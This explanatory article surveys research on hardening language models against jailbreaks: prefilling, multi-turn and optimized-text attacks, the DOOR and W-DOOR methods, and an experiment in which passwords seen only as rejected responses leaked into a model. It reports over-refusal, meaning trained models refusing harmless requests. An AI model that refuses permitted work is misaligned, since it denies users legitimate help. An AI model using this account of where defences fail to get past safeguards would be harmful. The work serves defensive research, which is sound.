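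Refusal training on harmful openings accounts for most of the improvement against prefilling. Adding the unlearning term makes a larger difference against the optimized text attacks. DPO also made the model less likely to refuse after a harmful opening than it was originally, which supports the criticism of DPO's loss.

Representation rerouting, an existing method that alters the model's internal representations to block harmful output, did better than DOOR against all the attacks except prefilling. On Gemma 2 2B, W-DOOR cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 34.6% to 0.5% and that of multi-turn attacks from 55.4% to 34.7%, but HellaSwag accuracy fell from 53.6% to 50.7%.

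### Costs of adversarial training

The benefit of a search can be narrow. The refusal data contained no long conversations, and DOOR barely improved Llama's resistance to attacks spread over several turns. A low success rate for the attacks tested may be little evidence of resistance to others.

W-DOOR also refused more harmless requests than the original model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the randomly cut openings were too short to contain anything harmful, so the model learned to refuse after harmless words. In their experiments, longer training reduced both over-refusal and the success rate of prefilling attacks, so reducing one need not increase the other.

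Over-refusal can also come from the mix of training prompts. Suppose a phrase is ten times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. If half the training requests are harmful, a request containing the phrase is harmful 91% of the time. If only 1% of requests in actual use are harmful, a request containing the phrase is harmful 9% of the time. A model that learned the 91% rate would refuse far too often. Ordinary conversations in the training data reduce this problem, but the developer has to choose how much weight to give them.

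Adversarial search also changes which responses are rejected. A response found this way may be very unlikely under the current policy, so lowering its probability further can cause the squeezing effect. If a separate unsafe model wrote it, the policy may learn to recognise that model's style instead of what makes the response harmful.

### Text that appears only as a rejected response

Training against a response can also teach the model what the response contains. Roger tested this by training a 160-million-parameter model on random passwords. Each password had 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26, so the model couldn't have known it beforehand.

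He first trained the model to write random passwords after the word "regular". He then used DPO to make 2,560 specific passwords less likely after the same word, repeating each one 60 times. In the last phase, he trained the model to write 95% of those passwords after a different word, "reverse", while continuing to use DPO to make all of them less likely after "regular". The remaining 5% appeared only as rejected responses.

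After "reverse", the model gave the tokens of these held-out passwords about 13% more probability than chance. Over 16 tokens, this made an entire password about seven times as likely as chance, though still almost impossible to guess. The effect appeared consistently across eight runs, but it required the two different prefixes, frozen weights in half the network during the second phase, and a small share of held-out passwords. It also appeared in only some of the models tested.

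Roger doesn't think this explains ordinary jailbreaks, because models have usually learned the harmful content in their original training. For example, a model would probably learn nothing new about chlorine from the vinegar answer. The risk is greater when an adversarial search finds a leaked password or an unknown security flaw, since a rejected response containing it adds new information to the training data.
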